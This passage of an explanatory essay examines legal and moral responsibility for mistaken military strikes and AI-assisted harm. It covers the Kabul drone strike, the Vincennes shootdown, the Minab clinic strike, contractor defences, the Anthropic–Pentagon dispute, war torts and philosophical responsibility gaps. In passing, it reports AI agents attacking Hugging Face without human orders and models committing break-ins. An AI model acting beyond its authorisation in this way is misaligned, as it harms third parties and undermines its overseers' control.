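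The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It removed some from their posts and reprimanded, counselled or retrained others, but brought no criminal charges. Investigators accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. Kumar recounts that the military nevertheless denied this was a war crime, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". A prosecutor who considered recklessness sufficient for a war crime would have had to ask what the crew and headquarters knew about the risk that they had the wrong building.

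On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his car for about eight hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack. The Pentagon defended the strike at first, but called it a "tragic mistake" after journalists investigated it. An Air Force review found that people had interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected, and that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. The review found no violation of the law of war, and in December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

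Discipline after these strikes seems to have depended less on the harm than on whether investigators could identify a procedure that someone had violated. The gunship's crew and headquarters had skipped existing checks, while the Kabul review mostly blamed errors of judgment. Lawfare expected the government to describe Minab as some kind of "tragic accident" too, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". An officer who used Maven exactly as the Pentagon had trained them to might escape discipline, as the analysts in Kabul did, even if the training was wrong.

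## Can victims make a state or its contractors pay for a mistaken strike?

A family that has lost its income in a mistaken strike may need money more than a conviction. A state can owe compensation for a strike even if nobody involved committed a crime, but victims can rarely make the state pay.

### What a state owes

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ, such as an air force, as the state's own. Malik and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out an attack. If the air force bombs the clinic, the bombing is the state's act whether an analyst or a program picked the building.

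Malik and colleagues also warn against relying on Article 8, which covers people outside the state, such as rebels it supports. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, interprets that rule strictly. In 1986 it held that the Contra rebels' abuses in Nicaragua were not acts of the United States, even though the US had financed, equipped and organised the rebels and helped select their targets. Software that an air force runs is not an outside group, so scholars who apply Article 8 to military AI make the case against the state unnecessarily hard.

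The strike must also have broken an international obligation. A claimant doesn't have to prove that any particular officer had a guilty state of mind, so the state is easier to hold responsible than its commanders. If the Minab strike violated the duty to take precautions, as several lawyers think, the United States owes full reparation, which means compensation and, where money isn't enough, an acknowledgement or apology. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States joined, already required states to pay for violations by their armed forces. But an attacker that took every feasible precaution and still hit a clinic may have broken no rule, in which case it owes nothing.

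### Why victims can seldom collect

American courts can hear claims against the federal government only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims, but it excludes claims arising from combat in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. Both exclusions apply to the Minab families' claims. An Iranian court could hear their case, but international law generally gives states immunity in each other's courts, and a judgment would be worth little without American assets to seize.

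Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and both sides must have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its general acceptance, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. In 2018 it announced that it was ending a 1955 treaty that Iran had used to sue it there several times. Iran now has no obvious way to bring the Minab strike before the court.

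Some victims of other wars have received compensation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council used a share of Iraq's oil revenue to pay about $52 billion to people, companies and governments harmed by the invasion of Kuwait. But Iraq had lost that war, while the United States can veto any Security Council resolution. In 2022 a Dutch court ruled that the Netherlands owed compensation for bombing a family compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the government couldn't show why it had considered the compound a military target. An American judge would have had to dismiss a similar claim without examining the government's reasons for the strike. A country's legislature can change the government's immunity in that country's courts.

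### The Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

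The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military one. Fogarty thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led them to misread correct data.

Yet the inquiry also recommended improving the displays. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to work out whether the plane was climbing by watching numbers change on a small console. Later analysts noticed that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a distant aircraft that really was descending. A crew member who looked up the old number could have read out accurate data about the wrong plane. A finding that the system worked as designed therefore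 doesn't clear its designers. The Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command.

Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families of 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The average was about $249,000 per victim. The United States expressed deep regret but paid *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting a legal obligation to do so. For comparison, the jury in Benavides v. Tesla valued the losses from one death and one serious injury at $129 million.

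### Why the families' lawsuits failed

Relatives of some victims also sued in California. They accused the government of negligence and the companies that built Aegis of designing it badly. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The judges accepted that courts can hear cases about military decisions, citing a 1900 case in which the Supreme Court had made the Navy return two captured fishing boats. But they ruled that the combat exclusion in the Federal Tort Claims Act barred the suit, even though Congress had never declared war on Iran. The exclusion applied regardless of how carefully the crew had acted or "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". The government would have been immune even if the crew had known that the plane was civilian.

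The court offered three reasons for the exclusion. Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits during combat. Compensating a few victims of negligence would make little sense when war deliberately harms so many other people. And few Americans would want to punish their own forces for mistakes they made while defending themselves.

The worry about lawsuits is reasonable when a captain has a few minutes to decide, but it hardly applies to planners who had weeks to check a fixed building. The objection to singling out a few victims is weaker still. Courts regularly compensate people harmed by someone's carelessness but not those who were merely unlucky, and the 1996 settlement singled out one group of war victims without apparent difficulty.

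Private companies have no sovereign immunity, so the court protected the makers of Aegis for a different reason. It held that armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against in combat, and that their weapons suppliers owe none either. It noted that the plane had left a shared airport, flown near a combat zone and not identified itself to the ship as civilian. None of this would be true of a school on a public map. Because the court dismissed the case, there was never a trial on whether the Aegis displays were defective.

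### Payments without an admission

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in *Koohi*, said the United States had paid the passengers' estates while deliberately not admitting wrongdoing. It has often made payments on the same terms since, though the amounts vary enormously.

| Attack | People killed | American payments |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air flight 655, 1988 | 290 | $300,000 or $150,000 for each of 248 Iranian victims |
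| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | $4.5 million for the dead and injured; $28 million for the building |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | $6,000 for each person killed; $3,000 for each person injured |

The payments seem to depend more on the bargaining power of the victims' government than on how badly the attackers behaved. China was an important trading partner with a damaged embassy and Iran had a case pending in The Hague, while the Afghan families had little to bargain with.

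Voluntary payments can arrive much faster than a court award, and they don't require a family to prove fault. But the government decides whether to pay, how much and to whom, and the family learns nothing about what went wrong. A 2019 law let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on such payments. Spending a full year's money on Minab would have provided about $19,000 for each of the 157 deaths counted by the UN mission. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) calls for both reparations and the truth about the strike, and a payment without an admission would not provide the truth.

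### The defence for government contractors

Victims who can't sue the government may sue its suppliers. The suppliers' main protection comes from Boyle v. United Technologies, a 1988 Supreme Court case. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. The court reasoned that nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, so a state's liability law shouldn't make the manufacturer pay for that choice.

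A supplier has to meet three conditions to use this defence:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence generally fails if the product is a standard commercial one or if the specifications didn't address the feature that caused the harm. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

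Lower courts later gave contractors in war zones much broader protection, until the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed it in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor ran services at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan. A Taliban operative who worked there built a bomb with tools he didn't need for his job, walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour and blew himself up. He killed five people and left Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, permanently disabled. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had not supervised him as its contract required. An appeals court still dismissed Hencely's suit, reasoning that liability law should not apply to combat operations under military command.

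The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Federal law blocks such a suit only when the military ordered or authorised the contractor's conduct, and it had done neither with Fluor's lax supervision. Hencely can now continue his case but has not yet won damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that the ruling also overturns the broad tests that other appeals courts had used, and that Congress could restore contractors' protection by statute.

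The majority opinion does not mention Koohi. Koohi protected the makers of Aegis whether or not the government had chosen the disputed design, which resembles the blanket rule that the Supreme Court rejected. But the enemy attacked Hencely, an American soldier, whereas American fire killed the passengers in Koohi. A judge could still hold that weapons makers owe no duty to the people their customers shoot at. Suppliers of targeting software can no longer be very confident that Koohi protects them, though courts may still follow it.

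### When the government did not specify how a model behaves

Suppose the clinic patients' families sue the tool vendor in an American court, arguing that the software should have warned users that its record of the "depot" was three years old. The contractor defence would depend on what the government had asked for.

| What the contract required | What the vendor did | Does the defence apply? |
|---|---|---|
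| No warnings about old records, because they slow users down | Explained the danger and left the warnings out | Probably |
| No warnings about old records | Hid tests showing that users missed old records without them | No; it failed to warn the government |
| A warning for any record over a year old | Delivered software that didn't give one | No; the product didn't conform |
| Nothing on the subject | Left the warnings out | Generally not; the government made no choice |

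A language model is harder to classify. Suppose the software displayed the record's age correctly, but a model that summarised the file for the commander left it out. Nobody specified that omission; it resulted from the model's training. The contract might require only that summaries be accurate in 95 percent of tests. The vendor could argue that the government accepted a 5 percent error rate, which included this error. The families could answthat the government did not choose this particular error by accepting that some would occur. Boyle's reasoning favours the families, because the defence exists to protect the government's design choices.

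A model developer might also argue that it sold the government a non-standard product. According to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of dedicated models with different safeguards from the civilian versions, since March 2025. But a developer can adapt a product for a customer without building it to the customer's precise specifications.

Another problem is that the duty to warn gives developers no reason to test their models. Suppliers have to disclose only the dangers they know about, so a developer that barely tests its model has little to disclose. The duty does discourage suppliers from hiding the results of tests they have run.

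The vendor's best argument may be that the commander ordered the strike, so the families are really challenging a military decision, which Hencely still protects. If a court accepted this, human review would shield the vendor even if the commander had no realistic chance to notice the missing date. The families would have to focus their claim on the software and show that a warning would probably have changed the outcome.

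In his dissent in *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that contractors in such trials would blame the military, demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders. He is probably right about their tactics. Palantir has said of Minab that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data, and to test that claim a court would have to examine the Pentagon's databases. The government can refuse to release state secrets, and a judge may have to dismiss a case that the parties can't argue without them.

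Foreign victims have occasionally won against a contractor. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia awarded three Iraqis $42 million from CACI, which had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison. But that case concerned deliberate abuse, and the award came 16 years after they sued.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

How much a supplier should pay depends partly on how much control it has over the use of its product, which the Pentagon and Anthropic have disputed since early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. The label excludes Claude from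 the Pentagon's systems, including those that other contractors supply.

Anthropic's limits would probably not have prevented the strike. Dario Amodei thinks any use of Claude stayed within the company's red lines because humans made the decision to strike.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the Pentagon's reasons for the label. Officials pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model's "guardrails" and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor about using Claude in a military operation abroad, which made them doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested that this had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

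On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude a product if someone might "manipulate" it so that it doesn't perform its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch did not decide the case in Anthropic's favour, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the military can't use one old version forever.

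Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. Under that reading, an honest company that openly enforces its contract would not be a security risk. Her reading seems more natural, since almost any supplier that updates its software can change how it works. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors, though the CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in court.

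In August the Northern District of California had struck down a separate designation, made under a narrower law, as unlawful retaliation (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

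### Can a supplier answer for a model it may not control?

The September ruling concerned procurement, and no court has applied it to a claim for compensation. But a victim's lawyer could use it to argue that Anthropic's influence over Claude, which made the company a security risk, also makes it easier to sue. If Anthropic determines Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, the government has not specified that behaviour, and the contractor defence becomes hard to establish.

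A supplier that gives up its influence can argue the opposite. If it can't restrict how the military uses its model, see the records or correct a deployed version, it can't prevent misuse or learn from mistakes. A contract allowing "any lawful use" doesn't solve this. It excludes strikes that violate the law of war, but the supplier may never find out that its model was involved in one.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. A rifle maker does not control where soldiers aim but can still be responsible if the barrel explodes. Likewise, a model developer could answer for faults present at delivery, while the military answered for its choice of targets. The comparison does not fit faults that appear only in use, such as a tendency to drop dates from certain kinds of file. A developer cannot find and correct these without records of what went wrong. The Pentagon could share those records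 with the company's cleared staff without giving the company a veto over any operation, and could then reasonably expect it to answer for faults it had seen and not corrected.

### Crootof's proposal for war torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes avoiding these disputes by making states pay. In 2016 she used the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons when no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong, which leads to compensation rather than punishment. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful strikes. A state would owe money for harming civilians even if its forces had taken every required precaution. Prosecutors could still charge individuals with war crimes.

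States have accepted a similar rule for satellites. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches one must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, however careful the country was. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed, without admitting liability. But satellites seldom hit anyone, so that promise was much cheaper than a promise to pay for every civilian death in a war.

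Liability could also give armed forces a financial reason to check their targets. At the 1996 rates, compensation for the about 120 children and 37 adults killed at Minab would total roughly $29 million, if all the adults were wage earners. That would have paid for 16 years of the nine posts Central Command had cut from its civilian-harm team, assuming each post cost $200,000 a year.

That incentive works only if the payments affect the people who make the decisions. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to votes rather than money, because taxpayers fund the compensation. A law could reduce this problem by charging the payments to the responsible command's budget, although Congress might increase that budget the next year to cover them.

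Another objection is that a fixed price could turn an unlawful killing into an ordinary expense. A rich state might pay and continue the strikes, while a poor state defending itself against invasion could face claims it can't afford. Charging for lawful strikes also weakens the distinction between an attacker who took every precaution and one who took none. Higher payments for unlawful strikes would preserve some of that distinction, but victims would again need the military's records to prove what happened.

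The greatest obstacle to a treaty on war torts is that the states that carry out the most airstrikes would owe the most, so they have the least reason to sign. But a single country could act without a treaty. The US Congress, for example, could give foreign civilians a right to fixed payments without letting anyone sue over a commander's decision. An independent office would decide claims, and the Pentagon's budget would fund the payments. Families would need to prove only that an American weapon had harmed them, which was largely clear at Minab within two weeks.

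## Can there be a harm for which no one is responsible?

A fixed payment would spare families the search for someone to blame. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap think this search can fail even when investigators have every record, because no human can fairly be blamed.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with how people assign responsibility for harm caused by ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Each is responsible for what he could control. A machine that learns disrupts this arrangement, because its behaviour keeps changing with experience after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns the building's traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive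 misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, and it couldn't have removed such errors in advance because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow argues that its programmers aren't responsible for choices it has learned to make, just as parents aren't responsible for what their grown-up children do. An officer can be held responsible for using a weapon that sometimes misses, such as artillery, but not for the actions of one that really chooses its own targets. And nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to take the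 blame.

The argument has three premises, a conclusion and a further premise that turns the conclusion into a problem:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who builds, sells or uses a learning machine can control or foresee its actions well enough.
3. The machine can't be to blame.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, no one is to blame.
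5. Someone ought to be to blame.

*Instrumental Robots* (2020) describes the gap as this mismatch between premises 4 and 5. Sparrow defends premise 5 by arguing that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He concludes that armed forces should not use such weapons. Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to change its moral and legal practices instead.

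Sparrow accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he thought it would return once pilots relied on a computer to interpret the radar. The commander in the clinic example is in roughly that position. Matthias also discussed programs that write other programs, which puts machine-generated code between programmers and their product. Today's coding agents do this too, but the language models behind them generally don't keep learning from each customer, as the lift in his example did, so their developers can test a fixed version many times before releasing it.

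### Which premises do the replies deny?

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies that responsibility gaps exist. John Danaher summarises Tigard's case in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If investigators can trace a harm to a human, that person is responsible, so premise 2 is false. If they can't, and the machine can't be responsible either, nobody has grounds to demand a culprit, so premise 5 is false. Tigard also suggests that some machines could bear some kinds of responsibility, which would make premise 3 false.

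Matthias gives an example that supports the objection to premise 5. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole because signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, the public pays for the loss, and no one considers this a moral failure. However, the accident hurt no one. When people are killed in a clinic, their families may have to accept that nobody deserves blame, but they can still demand an explanation.

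Danaher himself thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs somebody, as when someone must decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator, leaving the choice to a machine can spare that person guilt they don't deserve. This view also denies premise 5. The argument is humane when applied to hospitals, but it is risky for armed forces because commanders shouldn't find it easier to order a strike when using software spares them the guilt.

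In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues against premise 2. He imagines an automated car factory that runs only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car instead of stopping. The person didn't foresee the new design, but chose to start a system known to adapt. Likewise, Calderonio argues, an officer who activates an autonomous weapon controls whether it runs and can foresee that it may make mistakes.

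The disagreement depends on what a person has to foresee. Premise 2 is plausible if it means that nobody can predict a machine's exact action, but blame doesn't usually require such precise foresight. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in, causing an explosion that burned a boy. The House of Lords still held the workmen's employer liable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. If premise 1 requires only this kind of foresight, premise 2 is often false. A company that has seen a model do severe harm in 80 percent of simulations can foresee such harm, even if it can't predict the model's exact actions.

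Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it, arguing that we can know how often lifts perform well without knowing who is responsible when one fails. That is true, but an error rate can show whether it was careless to put the lift into service. Whoever pressed the start button could have prevented the harm, but may not have done anything wrong. The shop's engineer, for example, started the coding agent, but he may have relied on the vendor's assurances. Calderonio himself says his argument may narrow the gap without closing it.

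Other philosophers would let people accept responsibility for things they can't control. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does. Nyholm and Lang recommend something similar for medical AI whose reasoning doctors can't inspect. Goetze (2022) goes further and argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they build, even when no human is blameworthy.

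These proposals accept premise 1 for blame but deny that every kind of responsibility requires control. A general who has signed a blank check can owe the families an explanation, an apology and perhaps a resignation, but signing can't make the general guilty of something they couldn't have prevented. The signer's rank also matters, because a general can change how the armed forces test and use the robot, while a lieutenant who signs is just a convenient person to punish.

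Ordinary people seem less troubled by the responsibility gap than philosophers are. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in which participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold humans responsible for harm done by AI systems under their supervision. Sceptics of the gap can take this as support, but it fits Elish's moral crumple zone equally well, since people may blame whoever was nearest. The experiment measured willingness to blame, so it doesn't settle whether the blame is justified.

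### How much did Nissenbaum explain in 1996?

Eight years before Matthias, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer failures. None requires a machine that learns.

| Barrier | How it protects people from blame | A case of it |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Each person or company contributed only a part | The clinic strike, with its analyst, contractor, lawyer and commander |
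| Bugs | People accept errors as a normal feature of software | Suppliers who argue that AI output is simply unpredictable |
| The computer as scapegoat | People talk as if the machine had acted by itself | News reports that Replit's agent had "panicked" |
| Ownership without liability | A company profits from software and disclaims the damage | Consumer terms that cap the vendor's liability at $100 |

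These barriers explain most of what went wrong in the real cases. No machine had learned anything unexpected in the Therac-25, Horizon or Belgrade embassy cases. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, makes a related point about targeting, in which many people share each decision even without autonomous systems.

Matthias has since put more emphasis on power. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he says that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is closer to Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership than to his own earlier complaint about learning.

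One of the barriers now also works in reverse. A company that sells an AI tool has a reason to protect the tool's reputation, so it may prefer to blame a person, as Amazon did over Kiro. The Post Office did the same for Horizon, with far worse consequences for the people it blamed.

Machine learning does make the excuse about bugs harder to answer. A physicist reproduced the Therac-25's fault, and CrowdStrike found the mismatch that crashed its customers' computers. A harmful tendency in a language model isn't written in any line of code, and Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' break-ins. Even an honest developer may be unable to say what went wrong. But it can still say what it tested, which warnings it received and why it released the model anyway, and those are usually the facts that matter for blame.

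### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that philosophers have run several problems together:

- In a **culpability gap**, nobody deserves blame.
- In a **moral accountability gap**, people can't explain their own decisions to others, as when a doctor can't give the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
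- In a **public accountability gap**, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body.
- In an **active responsibility gap**, people aren't aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm in the first place.

Matthias and Sparrow argue about culpability, so even a perfect reply to them would leave the other gaps open. The public silence over Minab is a gap in public accountability, and the Pentagon could close much of it by publishing its report. If the shop's reviewer approves code he doesn't understand, he may be culpable and also unable to explain his decision. Telling him to take more responsibility won't help unless the shop gives him time to read the code.

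Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that the many-hands problem produced culpability gaps in bureaucracies and companies long before AI. They are right that AI adds new versions, because it brings in more parties and gives each a better excuse. Longo lists some of these excuses, all of which could be true. The data scientists say that they chose good metrics, the testers that the system met its requirements, the managers that they took expert advice, and the operators that the system acted autonomously.

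### How an approval rule can create a gap

Logicians have shown that a responsibility gap can arise with no machine involved. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a strict test in which a person is responsible for an outcome if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did.

Suppose two officers decide separately on the clinic strike, and it goes ahead unless both object. Both approve it. Neither could have stopped the strike alone, because the other's approval would have been enough, so by this test neither is responsible. Now suppose the strike needs both approvals. Either officer could have stopped it by refusing, so both are responsible. Only the approval rule differs between the two cases.

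| Approval rule | If the strike happens, who could have stopped it alone? | If it doesn't happen, who could have ensured it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| It proceeds unless both object | Neither | Either |
| It proceeds only if both approve | Either | Neither |
| One officer decides | That officer | That officer |

Requiring both approvals therefore moves the responsibility gap to strikes that don't happen. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with American nuclear missiles. The president must order a launch, and two officers must then turn keys that are 12 feet apart. All three are responsible for a launch, since any of them could have prevented it. If a necessary launch does not happen, none is responsible, because none could have guaranteed it. If a software company requires two approvals for every change, nobody may be responsible when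 an urgent security fix is delayed all weekend. Most organisations should accept this gap for airstrikes, where a wrongful attack is usually worse than a delay, but the choice is less obvious for security fixes.

Having people decide in order doesn't always close the responsibility gap. Suppose a strike proceeds unless two officers both object, and the second officer sees the first one's decision. If the first objects, the second has the final say and is responsible if they approve. But if the first approves, the second cannot stop the strike, and the first could not have counted on the second to object, so neither is responsible.

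Few armed forces would write a rule that a strike proceeds unless two people object, but the same structure can arise by accident. If correcting a database record requires one person to notice a change and another to enter it, the outdated record stays unless both act. The 2019 remarks about the school in Minab seem to have been lost in this way.

Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see what has already happened, a decision procedure has no responsibility gaps only if, however events unfold, one person can at some point secure either result alone. In their example, a dean may decide a question or pass it to a committee of three. No committee member can determine the vote alone, but the dean remains responsible because the dean could have decided. The dean would still be responsible if a computer program replaced the committee. This supports Calderonio's point about the start button,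 at least where one person really had the authority to decide without the machine.

Responsibility for a harm requires knowing how to prevent it as well as having the power to. Naumov and Tao describe a man who has to draw one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have drawn the other, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible for his choice. An officer is in the same position if she is ordered to bomb one of two buildings, one of which is a clinic, and the files on both are equally convincing. If she may refuse the order, she knows how to avoid hitting the clinic. Her authority to refuse is therefore part of what makes her responsible, and a commander who punishes refusals takes on much of that responsibility.

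This definition of responsibility is also too narrow for moral blame. It comes from Harry Frankfurt, who stated the principle in 1969 to attack it. If a man commits a murder of his own accord, while somebody stands ready to force him should he hesitate, he can't avoid the killing but still seems to blame for it. Two officers who eagerly approve a strike on a building they know to be a clinic are also to blame, even if neither could have stopped it. The logic identifies a procedure that lets each person truthfully say, "I couldn't have prevented it", although whoever designed that procedure could have chosen another.

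Organisations could look for such procedures in advance. Jiang and Naumov prove that this is computationally very hard in general, because the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no decision. With one decision each, twenty people produce more than a million combinations, but a chain of seven produces only 128, which a computer can check instantly.

### Where blame could really run out

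A harm is no one's fault only if nobody had reason to expect it and everyone involved had tested, warned and supervised as well as could reasonably be asked. OpenAI's agents came close to Sparrow's scenario when they attacked Hugging Face without human orders, but staff had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. Once a new kind of harm is known, later developers can foresee it, so a repeat will usually be someone's fault. New models may still behave in new ways, so a few faultless accidents will probably remain, as they do in medicine and aviation.

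Small faults that add up to a terrible result may be a more common problem. Suppose six people each made a slip in the clinic's file that would ordinarily deserve a reprimand. Six reprimands seem inadequate for dozens of deaths, but punishing one of the six for the whole disaster would be unjust. The air force can fairly bear more blame than any of them, because it arranged the work so that ordinary slips could combine.

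*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) separates not knowing whom to blame from having control in the wrong place. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better records can identify who ignored a warning, but they can't help an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target and no means of checking it. The armed force has to give that officer more control or move the decision to somebody who has it.

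Compensating victims without assigning blame would solve part of the problem. Under strict liability statutes, an injured customer can win compensation without proving carelessness, and Crootof's war torts would do the same for civilians harmed in war. Neither requires a court to decide what a machine's programmer could have foreseen. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that focusing only on liability leaves out other valuable parts of responsibility, such as having to explain what happened.

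Kiener (2024) suggests that a blameless person may still have to answer for a harm. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but Kiener thinks he must answer for what happened in a way that a passer-by need not. An organisation that uses AI could have the same duty to pay, explain and correct the cause after a faultless accident. Some victims would still want to see someone punished, but nobody should be if nobody was at fault.

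If somebody was at fault, payment alone lets that person escape accountability. An armed force that could settle every claim from its budget without an inquiry would have less reason to find out who ignored a warning. A compensation scheme should therefore pay victims promptly without ending the investigation.
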